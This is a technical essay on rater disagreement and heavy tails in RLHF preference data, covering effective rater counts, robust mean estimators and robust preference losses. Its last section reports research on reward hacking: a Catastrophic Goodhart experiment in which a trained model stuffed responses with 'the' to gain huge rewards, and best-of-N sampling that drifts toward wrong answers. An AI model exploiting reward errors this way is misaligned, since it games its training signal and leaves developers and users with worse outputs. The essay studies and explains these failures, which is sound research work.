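Correlated errors are easier to measure on tasks with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models classify about 1,000 items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

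Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings. These results matter for developers who replace human raters with models, but they don't measure how correlated people's errors are.

Agreement can also make a biased panel look trustworthy. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their ratings cuts the independent noise to 0.29 of one evaluator's, but it reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 evaluators with independent biases would.

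### When a few raters do most of the work

A tail index below two can matter even if every rating lies between 0 and 4, because the number of labels per rater can have a heavy tail. Suppose rater $i$ contributes $w_i$ labels and has a lasting tendency, such as strictness or a liking for bullet points, that affects all of them. If these tendencies are independent and have variance $\tau^2$, they add

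$$\tau^2\,\frac{\sum w_i^2}{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}$$

to the variance of the pooled average. For this part of the error, the effective number of raters is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}.$$

Four raters with 10 labels each and a fifth with 60 count as $100^2/4{,}000 = 2.5$ raters.

This affects what a reward model learns from the whole dataset, such as how much to reward bullet points. The mean rating of a single response is unaffected, because each rater usually contributes only one label to it.

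Raters' lasting tendencies can greatly affect how many raters to use per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared simulations that did and didn't track each rater's behaviour across items. Tracking it raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for DICES, a dataset of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset.

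Now suppose the number of labels per rater has a tail index $a$ between 1 and 2. The mean workload is finite, so the total grows like $n$. The largest workload is of order $n^{1/a}$, and the sum of squares is of the same order as the square of the largest, $n^{2/a}$. Hence

$$n_{\text{eff}} \;\propto\; \frac{n^2}{n^{2/a}} = n^{\,2-2/a}.$$

In *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, Gabaix (2011) proved the equivalent result for companies. If company sizes have a heavy enough tail, the fortunes of the largest few don't average out across a national economy.

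With an index of 1.5, the exponent is 2/3, so 1,000 raters count as roughly 100. Recruiting ten times as many raters multiplies the effective number by only 4.6. The rule omits a constant that depends on the few most prolific raters and therefore varies even between very large datasets. For an exact Pareto distribution with index 1.5, the constant is typically about 1.8, so 1,000 raters would count as about 180.

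If the index $a$ is below 1, the effective number of raters stops growing. Ladoucette and Teugels (2005), in *Asymptotic analysis for the ratio of the random sum of squares*, proved that the inverse of the effective number approaches a random positive quantity whose mean is $1-a$. For an index of 0.5, that mean is one half, which corresponds to about two raters.

### How uneven are real workloads?

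Workloads in Community Alignment don't look heavy-tailed in this sense. The 3,603 raters made 233,319 comparisons, with a mean of 65 each and a median of 67. A heavy upper tail would normally pull the mean well above the median. The most prolific rater completed 249 conversations, nearly ten times the median of 26. If workloads followed a Pareto distribution with index 1.5, the largest among this many raters would typically be about 150 times the median.

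The effective number of raters is at least the total number of labels divided by the most labels any one rater gave. For Community Alignment, this lower limit is about 360 if conversations contain similar numbers of comparisons, and the true figure is probably much higher.

Work can be spread more unevenly among raters in volunteer projects. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), which describes a public dataset with 461,292 quality ratings, reports that a few "power users" contributed a significant share of the dataset. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), 170 mostly volunteer raters labelled Icelandic blog comments, with a mean of 113.7 labels each and a median of 27.5. A Pareto distribution with an index of about 1.15 has the same ratio of mean to median, but so does a lognormal distribution with finite variance, so the mean and median alone can't determine the tail index. *You Are What You Annotate*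 (2023) found that a small group produced most of the labels in four of eight datasets with multiple raters, none of them preference datasets.

Having too few raters can be a bigger problem than a heavy tail. Five people supplied all the dollar amounts in CardinalPrefs, so its effective number of raters can't exceed five, even if they split the work equally.

Developers can limit the influence of prolific raters by capping the number of labels per person or giving each rater equal weight. Equal weighting changed little in one small test, which used the 44 inconsistent pairs of PRISM scores that Ghafouri and colleagues classified. The average gap was 35.0 points with each pair weighted equally and 33.2 with each rater weighted equally. The change was less than one point within each type of inconsistency. This suggests that prolific raters didn't drive the result, but it doesn't show how reweighting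 would affect a trained reward model.

### Does a rater judge the same thing twice?

The theorems also require judgements to come from a single distribution. Even one person's judgements may not meet this requirement if they depend on wording or mood. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM and PluriHarms for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

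They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts. Many of those pairs probably contain different responses, which can deserve different scores, so the 20% figure is more convincing.

The PluriHarms figure covers only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other. The three pairs with equivalent meanings are a fairer test, and in those, 29% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave a request to override a reactor's safety controls a harm score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

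Averaging reduces independent noise, but the less consistent raters were also more lenient, and part of that difference remains in any average that includes them. Ghafouri and colleagues found no distinct group of bad raters to remove. Consistency varied gradually, and age, education and politics barely predicted it.

To see whether this changes verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. Using only the more consistent half of raters, instead of all of them, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The paper's headline figure of 18.6% is close to the two counts combined, 28 of 150, so it probably overstates the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

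Repeating questions also can't detect raters who consistently interpret a question differently from one another. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater could score consistently, but the mean of their scores would still combine three different qualities.

Raters can also agree on what they see but apply different thresholds. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied posts that three people had labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, the raters were split only between hateful and offensive. Raters had also highlighted the words behind their decisions, and the highlights overlapped about as much between raters who chose different labels as between those who agreed. This suggests different thresholds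 rather than careless reading. The posts aren't preference data, and Muhumuza and colleagues hypothesise that the finding extends to RLHF.

### When the mean describes nobody

In the earlier example of two camps, 60% of raters score a response around 4 and 40% around 1. The mean is 2.8, which is 1.2 points from one camp and 1.8 from the other. With 1,000 independent raters, the standard error of the mean is about 0.05, so the developer knows the mean very precisely, although hardly anyone would give the response a 3.

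Raising the larger camp's share of raters from 60% to 70% moves the mean by 0.3 points, six times that standard error. If each response goes to a batch of raters from only one camp, chosen at random, the raters' errors have a correlation of about 0.9, and five raters give about as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

Small panels can't reliably show whether raters fall into opposing camps. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that estimates of polarization become more reliable with more raters, but only slightly beyond about 20. Public preference datasets often have three to five raters per item, so an analyst has to combine many items or use information about the raters.

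A population can vary widely without splitting into camps. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among responses reflecting different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied a lot within every country, but the overall distribution had one peak near the balanced position. This is evidence against a simple two-camp split, although each person's score averaged several prompts, which could hide sharp splits on individual ones.

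### Can several responses be right?

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often accept several responses, and that choosing one winner discards this information. They asked 20 Malaysian participants about 107 prompts based on local online discussions. Each prompt had three responses from language models, and three participants independently marked each response as acceptable or not. A participant could accept all three or none.

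For 85 prompts (79%), two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. Keeping only the most accepted response for each prompt would discard between 30% and 80% of acceptances, depending on the response's position in the list. For example, on a question about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted practical workplace advice, and two also accepted a response about national identity.

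The 79% is weaker evidence of shared views than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted each one at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one response with majority support. Likewise, participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time, close to the 72% expected if they had accepted responses at random. The written reasons are better evidence that some of these judgements reflected real views, but Chua and colleagues present only selected examples.

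The criticism also applies more to picking winners than to averaging. If all three participants accept one response and two accept another, the responses' mean scores are 1 and 0.67, which shows that most participants accepted the second response too. A developer who records only the winner loses this information.

### Why the population mean can still be the right target

A mean can be useful even if it matches no one's opinion. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) explicitly targets the share of a population that prefers one response. If 60% prefer B, the correct value is 0.6, even though each rater prefers either A or B. The average vote of $m$ independent raters is an unbiased estimate of this share, and its variance falls as $1/m$.

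The population share is also the best single prediction of how a new rater will vote, if we measure accuracy by squared error. If the true share is $p$ and we predict $q$, the expected squared error is

$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.6$, predicting 0.6 gives an expected squared error of 0.24, while predicting a certain vote for B gives 0.40. The same reasoning supports using the mean in the example with two camps. The average squared distance from raters' scores is 2.41 for the mean of 2.8 and 3.85 for the majority's score of 4.

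If one model has to give everyone the same response and raters use comparable scales, the population mean is a reasonable compromise, even when it conflicts with the majority vote. If the model can ask users what they want or adapt to them, the developer also needs to know about the different camps of raters.

In either case, the estimate applies only to the population the raters represent. If all the raters come from one company's workforce, adding more of them gives a more precise estimate of that workforce's average opinion, which may differ from that of the model's users.

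## What should replace the mean if the tails are heavy?

Graded ratings and votes have a finite variance, so heavy tails give developers no reason to stop averaging them. However, one extreme judgement can dominate the mean of open-ended amounts. Several other estimators limit this effect, but few work with three to five raters. When judgements are skewed, the simplest of these alternatives also estimate something other than the mean.

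### Five alternatives on nine judgements

Suppose nine raters say how many dollars an improvement is worth to them, and the answers arrive in this order:

$$3,\ 1,\ 5,\ 2,\ 100,\ 4,\ 6,\ 2,\ 3.$$

The mean is 14, more than twice what eight of the nine raters named. Without the 100 it would be 3.25.

The median is the middle value after sorting, which is 3. It would still be 3 if the largest answer were a million.

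A trimmed mean that drops one value from each end is 3.6.

To compute the median of means, we split the judgements into blocks, average each block and take the median of the averages. Blocks of three in order of arrival have averages of 3, 35.3 and 3.7, so the estimate is 3.7. The extreme judgement distorts only one of the averages, and the median is one of the other two. But the result depends on the split, and other splits of the same nine amounts give estimates from 2.7 to 5.

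Catoni's estimator, from 2012, starts from the fact that the mean is the value $y$ at which the differences $x_i - y$ add up to zero. It replaces each difference with a function that grows much more slowly:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \psi\big(\alpha(x_i-y)\big)=0, \qquad \psi(x)=\log\!\left(1+x+\tfrac{x^2}{2}\right)\ \text{for } x\ge 0,$$

with $\psi(-x) = -\psi(x)$. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, suggest $\alpha = \sqrt{2/(n\sigma^2)}$ as one reasonable setting, which means supplying a standard deviation $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 2$, roughly the spread of the eight ordinary amounts, the estimate is 6.5. With the sample standard deviation of 32.3, which the extreme judgement has inflated, it is 12.9, hardly better than the mean.

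Other choices of $\psi$ give more protection. Van Parys and Zwart (2026) explain in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* that Catoni's guarantee holds for any non-decreasing function between two logarithmic curves. The flattest such function stops growing at $\log 2$. With $\sigma = 2$, it gives an estimate of 3.6.

The last option is to average the logarithms and convert back, which gives 4.2. The next table also shows the results if the largest answer is 1,000 instead of 100.

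| Estimator | Largest answer 100 | Largest answer 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14.0 | 114.0 |
| Median | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Trimmed mean, one from each end | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Median of means, three blocks | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Catoni, logarithmic $\psi$, $\sigma = 2$ | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| Catoni, flattest $\psi$, $\sigma = 2$ | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Average of logarithms | 4.2 | 5.5 |

Averaging logarithms avoids the infinite variance that a Pareto variable can have, because the variable's logarithm has an exponential tail whatever the tail index. It also helps if raters use different personal units, as the punitive-damages jurors seemed to, because each unit becomes a constant added to that rater's logarithms, which is easy to estimate and subtract. But the method can't handle zero or negative amounts, and converting the result back to an estimate of the mean requires knowing the shape of the distribution, which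 is in doubt.

### Guarantees with a finite variance

Suppose we want a bound that the error exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. If we know only that the variance $\sigma^2$ is finite, Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of $\sigma/\sqrt{n\delta}$ for the mean of $n$ samples, and Lugosi and Mendelson note this is essentially the best possible. For a normal distribution, the bound grows only like $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$ as $\delta$ shrinks.

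The median of means achieves the same slow growth for every distribution with a finite variance. Split the judgements into $k$ blocks of $m$. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average lies within $2\sigma/\sqrt m$ of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further away than that only if at least half the blocks are, which has probability at most $e^{-k/8}$. Taking $k = 8\log(1/\delta)$, rounded up, gives an error of at most

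$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{32\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Catoni's estimator has a smaller constant, 2 instead of 32 for large $n$, and van Parys and Zwart confirm that no estimator can improve on it when $\delta$ is small. This table gives the guaranteed limits in units of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, beside the actual figures for averages of normal data.

| Chance of failure | Mean, any finite variance | Median of means | Catoni, large $n$ | Mean, normal data |
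|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 9.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 15 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| one in a million | 1,000 | 21 | 5.4 | 4.9 |

The median of means has a worse guarantee than the mean at a 5% failure rate, and a better one only at failure rates below about 0.6%. It is therefore mainly useful when a developer averages judgements for many thousands of responses and must avoid even a few very large errors.

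*Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) proves a guarantee of the same kind for the trimmed mean, but with large constants. Practical experience is more encouraging. The paper cites a 1977 comparison on real datasets in which trimming 10% of the values from each end was often among the very best methods, although a later analysis only partly agreed.

All three estimators need the failure rate in advance because it determines the number of blocks, the amount of trimming or the value of $\alpha$. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015) proves that no single estimator can achieve error limits like those for normal data over a range of failure rates for every finite-variance distribution. A single estimator can do this if the variance is known to within a constant factor.

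### With an infinite variance, no estimator restores the square-root rule

Suppose a judgement equals $c$ with probability $1/n$ and 0 otherwise. About 37% of panels of $n$ raters then contain only zeros, and the same is true if the rare value is $-c$. Any estimator must give the same answer for an all-zero panel in both cases. Since the true means are $c/n$ and $-c/n$, that answer is wrong by at least $c/n$ in one of them.

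A limit on the moments restricts how large $c$ can be. If the average of $|X|^p$ is at most $M$, then $c^p/n \le M$, and the unavoidable error can be as large as

$$\frac{c}{n} = M^{1/p}\,n^{-(1-1/p)}.$$

The best guaranteed rate depends on the highest finite moment, $p$. With $n$ raters, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ when $p = 2$, but only like $n^{-1/3}$ when $p = 1.5$. Devroye and colleagues prove the precise version of this result for any panel of more than five raters, and Lugosi and Mendelson show that the median of means attains this rate up to a constant.

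Judgements with tail index $a$ have finite moments of every order $p$ below $a$, and their ordinary average converges like $n^{-(1-1/a)}$. Robust estimators have almost exactly the same guaranteed rate. They make very large errors less likely, but halving a typical error still takes about as many raters. With an index of 1.5, reducing the probability that the error exceeds its limit from 5% to 0.005% multiplies the limit for the mean by about 100, but multiplies the guaranteed limit for the median of means by only about 1.5.

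This impossibility applies to estimating the mean without further assumptions. If the judgements are symmetrically distributed, the median estimates the same centre as the mean, and its error usually shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of judgements. For a Cauchy distribution, the median of 100 judgements has a standard error of about 0.16 half-widths, while their mean is no more precise than a single judgement.

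### What recent work adds

Van Parys and Zwart found the exact optimum for several classes of distribution. If the variance is at most $\sigma^2$, their estimator overshoots the mean by more than $\Delta$ with probability at most

$$\left(1+\frac{\Delta^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-n/2},$$

and no estimator can guarantee a faster exponential rate. The same limit applies to undershooting. For an error of one standard deviation, that is 18% in each direction with five raters and 0.1% with 20.

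They also determined the best possible constant in the error bound when only a moment between 1 and 2 is finite. For $p = 1.5$, it is about 1.09 at high confidence, compared with about 18 in the proven bound for the median of means. But using the optimal estimator requires knowing which moment is finite and how large it can be. The median of means requires neither, which matters for preference labels because a few hundred judgements are too few to estimate the tail index reliably.

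Some judgements may also be errors. Oliveira and colleagues show that if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of judgements has been corrupted in any way, the trimmed mean is still optimal up to a constant factor, even with infinite variance. But part of its error doesn't shrink with more raters. With finite variance, that part is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or about a tenth of a standard deviation if 1% of judgements are corrupt.

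Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, consider cases where an overestimate is worse than an underestimate. This fits reward-model training fairly well, because reinforcement learning steers the model toward responses whose scores are too high. For non-negative values, they recommend estimating the mean as the lowest mean of any distribution sufficiently close to the observed one. The chance that this estimate exceeds the true mean can fall exponentially with $n$, even with heavy tails. Subtracting a fixed margin from the ordinary mean doesn't achieve this, because one huge judgement can still raise the mean by more than the margin.

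*Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a hybrid that replaces each block average in the median of means with a robust estimate, because one extreme value can still ruin an ordinary block average. The method improved results on mathematical reasoning tasks, but it averages reward scores during reinforcement learning, not raters' labels.

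### Three or five raters

Most of these methods don't help a panel of three to five raters. For a 5% failure rate, the median of means needs 24 blocks, which takes 48 raters with two per block. With one rater per block, it is just the ordinary median. Catoni's guarantee at the same failure rate needs at least eight raters. That leaves the median and light trimming, which are identical for three raters.

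The median works surprisingly well on such small panels. Suppose $2m+1$ independent raters judge a response, and each exceeds a large value $x$ with probability about $c\,x^{-a}$. The median exceeds $x$ only if at least $m+1$ of the raters do, so

$$P(\text{median} > x) \approx \binom{2m+1}{m+1}\left(c\,x^{-a}\right)^{m+1} \propto x^{-(m+1)a}.$$

The median of $2m+1$ raters has a tail index $m+1$ times that of one rater. *There is a VaR beyond usual approximations* (2013) gives a density for ordered Pareto variables that implies the same index. Averaging after dropping the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest ratings also multiplies the index, by $k+1$.

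| Index for one rater | Mean of any panel | Median of 3 | Median of 5 | Mean of 5 after dropping one from each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |

If three raters' judgements have a tail index of 1.2, their mean has infinite variance, but their median has a tail index of 2.4 and therefore finite variance. If the judgements follow a Pareto distribution starting at 1, the mean exceeds 100 in about one panel of three in 300, and the median in about one in 21,000. The median of three raters has finite variance whenever the index for individual judgements is above 1, and the median of five whenever it is above 2/3.

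This protection reduces precision somewhat if the tails turn out to be light. On normal data, the median of three ratings is about 74% as efficient as the mean, equivalent to the mean of 2.2 raters. The median of five is about 70% as efficient, equivalent to 3.5 raters. Dropping the highest and lowest of five ratings and averaging the middle three retains 88%, so it is a good compromise unless the tails are extremely heavy. The loss is larger for graded ratings because the median ignores useful detail. For example, ratings of 4, 4 and 1 have the same median as three 4s.

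The median of a small panel is also a biased estimate of the population median if the judgements are skewed. For the Pareto distribution with index 1.2, the population median is 1.8 and the mean is 6. Over many panels, the median of three judgements averages 2.4, and the median of five averages 2.1. A reward model trained with squared error on medians of three would learn to predict 2.4, which depends on the panel size as well as on what raters think.

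### How hard one extreme label pulls in training

Developers can also train on every amount and change the loss. Let $e$ be the label minus the model's prediction. The derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction measures how strongly the label influences the prediction during training.

Half the squared error, $e^2/2$, has a pull of size $|e|$, with no upper limit. The absolute error, $|e|$, has a pull of 1 for every label that the prediction misses. The Huber loss, named after the statistician Peter Huber, combines them:

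$$\begin{cases} e^2/2 & \text{if } |e|\le\kappa,\\ \kappa|e|-\kappa^2/2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Its pull grows with the error up to the threshold $\kappa$ and then stays there.

| Loss | Pull of a 5 when the model predicts 3 | Pull of 100 | Pull of 1,000 | Best single score for the nine judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half squared error | 2 | 97 | 997 | 14 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
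| Huber, $\kappa = 2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |

Minimizing absolute error gives the median. The Huber loss behaves like the mean for ordinary labels and like the median for extreme ones, so it is usually the better choice when most amounts are informative. It requires a threshold that suits the units of the labels. If raters use very different personal units, a single threshold in dollars would cap the influence of nearly every label from one rater and none from another, so it is best to put the raters on a common scale first.

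Unlike taking medians beforehand, changing the loss works even with one label per pair. The model pools information from similar pairs, and capping each label's influence keeps any one of them from dominating.

### Flipped labels are a different problem

Much of the recent work on robust preference learning concerns binary labels that record the wrong winner, which has little to do with heavy tails. A flipped vote is no larger than any other vote, and under the usual log loss, the gradient of a single comparison with respect to the reward difference never exceeds one in magnitude. Random flips instead cause bias because, like careless answers, they move the vote share towards one half and shrink the Bradley–Terry difference, however many labels there are.

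Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each comparison its own correction term, $\delta_i$. If $d_i$ is the labelled winner's score lead, their method, R3M, fits

$$-\log\sigma(d_i+\delta_i)+\lambda|\delta_i| .$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps most corrections at zero. With the best $\delta_i$, the pull on the scores is the ordinary $\sigma(-d_i)$, capped at $\lambda$. R3M therefore limits the pull of outliers under the log loss, roughly as Huber's loss does for squared error. Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can recover the true rewards if the share of wrong labels shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

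With a cap, a label that strongly contradicts the model still has some influence. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) shows that this influence doesn't fade to zero in direct preference optimization or four of its variants, and that it has no limit in one variant, which uses a squared loss. The paper proposes a loss, Hölder-DPO, that makes the influence fade to zero by multiplying the ordinary pull by $\sigma(d)^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a positive setting. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from features such as response length. Its formula also makes the pull fade for labels that strongly contradict the model.

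| Method | Pull when the scores are equal | Labelled winner 2 points behind | 5 points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| R3M, $\lambda = 0.3$ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Xu and colleagues, flip probability 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Hölder-DPO, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The last two methods are effective if surprising labels are mostly mistakes. Fujisawa and colleagues assume that a model fitted to clean data would give flipped labels a probability close to zero, and Xu and colleagues attribute noise mainly to outside factors such as distraction. But Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 came from taste or unclear prompts. On such data, a loss that ignores labels to which the model gives low probability would also discard some sincere minority preferences, and it would discard more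 of them as the model became more confident.

### The mean and the median are different targets

The same objection is the strongest argument against using the median of open-scale amounts. If amounts follow a Pareto distribution with index 1.2, the 5% of raters with the strongest preferences account for 61% of the total value. These raters are already above the median, so they could all multiply their amounts by a thousand without changing it. If they have noticed that a medical answer could kill someone, using the median loses important information about how strongly they object.

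The mean also fits the structure of a reward model better. A reward model gives each response one score, so its differences have to add up: A's lead over C is A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Mean preference strengths always satisfy this if each rater's own strengths do. Medians may not, as these three raters show:

| Comparison | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
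| A over B | 1 | 1 | −5 | −1 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | −5 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| A over C | 2 | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4 |

By the medians, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A by 4. No set of scores can reproduce that.

The mean counts intensity properly only if a dollar means the same thing to every rater, and the evidence from punitive damages suggests that it often doesn't. The mean also gives raters an incentive to exaggerate. If five raters honestly name 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the rater who said 5 can raise the mean from 3 to 102 by saying 500 instead, while the median stays at 3. With a tail index of 1 or less, the mean may not exist, and with an index slightly above 1, a panel of five has little chance of estimating it well.

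For small panels, the median or a lightly trimmed mean is the safer label, but developers shouldn't simply delete the extreme amounts. They can ask more people about the responses that received them. If one rater on a panel of nine names 100 dollars, and a tenth of all raters would name a similar amount, the chance that at least one of 20 new raters will do so is 88%. If none does, the first answer was probably a mistake or a very rare view. If two or three do, the minority is real, and the developer has to decide how much its preferences should count.

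## Do heavy tails reappear in the reward model's scores?

A reward model's scores can be heavy-tailed even when rater disagreement is light-tailed. Most measurements suggest that open reward models have light-tailed scores, but these scores are very weak evidence of how raters disagree. If the errors in the scores are heavy-tailed, a standard safeguard in RLHF can fail, even when the errors have finite variance.

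### Two distributions that need not match

Raters can disagree about a single response or pair, but a reward model gives each response only one score. The tail of its scores therefore reflects how scores vary across responses.

A reward model's scores can be unbounded even when its training labels are bounded. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry score gap between two responses is 4.6 when 99% of raters prefer one of them and 9.2 when 99.99% do, and it grows without limit as the vote approaches unanimity. In practice, the gap stays finite because training stops or a penalty on large parameters limits it. The model also scores responses unlike any that raters saw, and the labels don't limit its errors on those responses.

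Suppose the true differences $d$ between pairs of responses follow a Pareto distribution with index 1.5, and each pair receives a very large number of votes. The tail of the fitted gaps then depends on the noise in the votes:

| Rater noise | Fitted gap when $d$ is large | Chance of a gap above $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (light tails) | $d$ | $s^{-1.5}$ |
| Cauchy (infinite variance) | $\log(\pi d)$ | about $5.6\,e^{-1.5s}$ |

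With logistic noise, raters' disagreement has light tails but the fitted gaps have infinite variance. With Cauchy noise it is the other way round.

### Large rewards at almost no cost

The usual RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting model $Q$ is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy $P$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} .$$

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether this penalty protects against errors in the reward model. They split the reward into true utility and an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than every exponential, a definition that includes the lognormal and all power laws.

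Their main theorem applies when the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. However high a target we set for the average reward, and however small a KL divergence we allow, some policy meets both conditions. We can construct one as follows:

1. Choose a very high reward $t$, and let $q$ be the small probability that the starting model's response exceeds it.
2. Raise this probability to $c/t$, for some constant $c$, by multiplying the probability of every such response by the same factor. Scale down the other responses slightly.
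3. The average reward rises by roughly $c$ or more, because a share $c/t$ of responses now earns at least $t$.
4. The KL divergence is at most about $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c}{tq}$.

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/q)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence falls to zero as $t$ increases. The table shows it for $c = 10$, using a Pareto distribution starting at 1, an exponential distribution with mean 1 and a standard normal distribution.

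| Reward $t$ | Share of responses above $t$ | Pareto, index 3 | Exponential | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 | 5 million |

A Pareto distribution with index 3 has finite variance, so the boundary at index 2 doesn't matter here. Any power law with a finite mean is enough.

The result applies to language models because they build responses one token at a time, so any given distribution over complete responses can be produced by some policy. If true utility is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence also keeps average utility close to its starting value. The reward can therefore grow without limit while the responses get no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

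The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. In the Pareto example with $t = 10{,}000$, the starting model exceeds $t$ about once in a trillion responses, so random sampling would almost never produce such a response. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow during training.

Training can find extreme rewards if small steps lead towards them. Kwa and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter language model on a reward with an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often "the" appeared. They adjusted the penalty during training to target a KL divergence of 0.5. The model eventually filled its responses with "the" and earned rewards above a billion. Clipping the rewards would have prevented this failure. The experiment shows that it can happen in RLHF, but not that ordinary reward models have errors like this.

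### Light tails aren't enough on their own

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average utility grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed. For example, suppose both are normal with mean zero, with a standard deviation of 2 for utility and 1 for error. Responses with reward $u$ then have an average utility of $0.8u$, so higher rewards continue to indicate better responses. But if errors follow a power law and utility is light-tailed, a very high reward almost always comes from a huge error.

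To illustrate the contrast, they simulated best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, with N up to 65,536. Utility had a standard deviation of 2. The errors had a standard deviation of 1, except for the Lévy errors, whose variance is infinite.

| Error distribution | Tail index | Utility of the chosen response as N grew |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | none | kept rising |
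| Lognormal | none | rose, then fell |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 5 | rose, then fell |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 3 | rose, then fell |
| Lévy | 0.5 | stayed close to zero |

The decline usually began when N was between about 100 and 1,000. With Lévy errors, the largest of N errors grows like $N^2$, so from the start the choice depended almost entirely on error. Even the other heavy-tailed errors, which have finite variance, made large N counterproductive.

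The independence assumption is a serious weakness of the encouraging result, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to fail in practice. In one of their examples, utility is standard normal. Responses with utility between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and all others have no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, yet nearly all very high rewards go to mediocre responses. As the reward rises, average utility approaches 1, not 0 as they state, because responses with utility near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach a high reward. With either limit, pushing the reward higher eventually stops improving utility.

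Real scores show a similar pattern. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had a larger variance. Suppose both sets of scores are normal, correct answers lead by $g$ on average, and the standard deviation is larger by $h$ for wrong answers. The highest-scoring wrong answer then catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

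$$N^\star = e^{g^2/(2h^2)} .$$

If correct answers score 1 point higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, $N^\star$ is about 260. Best-of-N sampling can therefore start to favour wrong answers even when the scores have normal tails.

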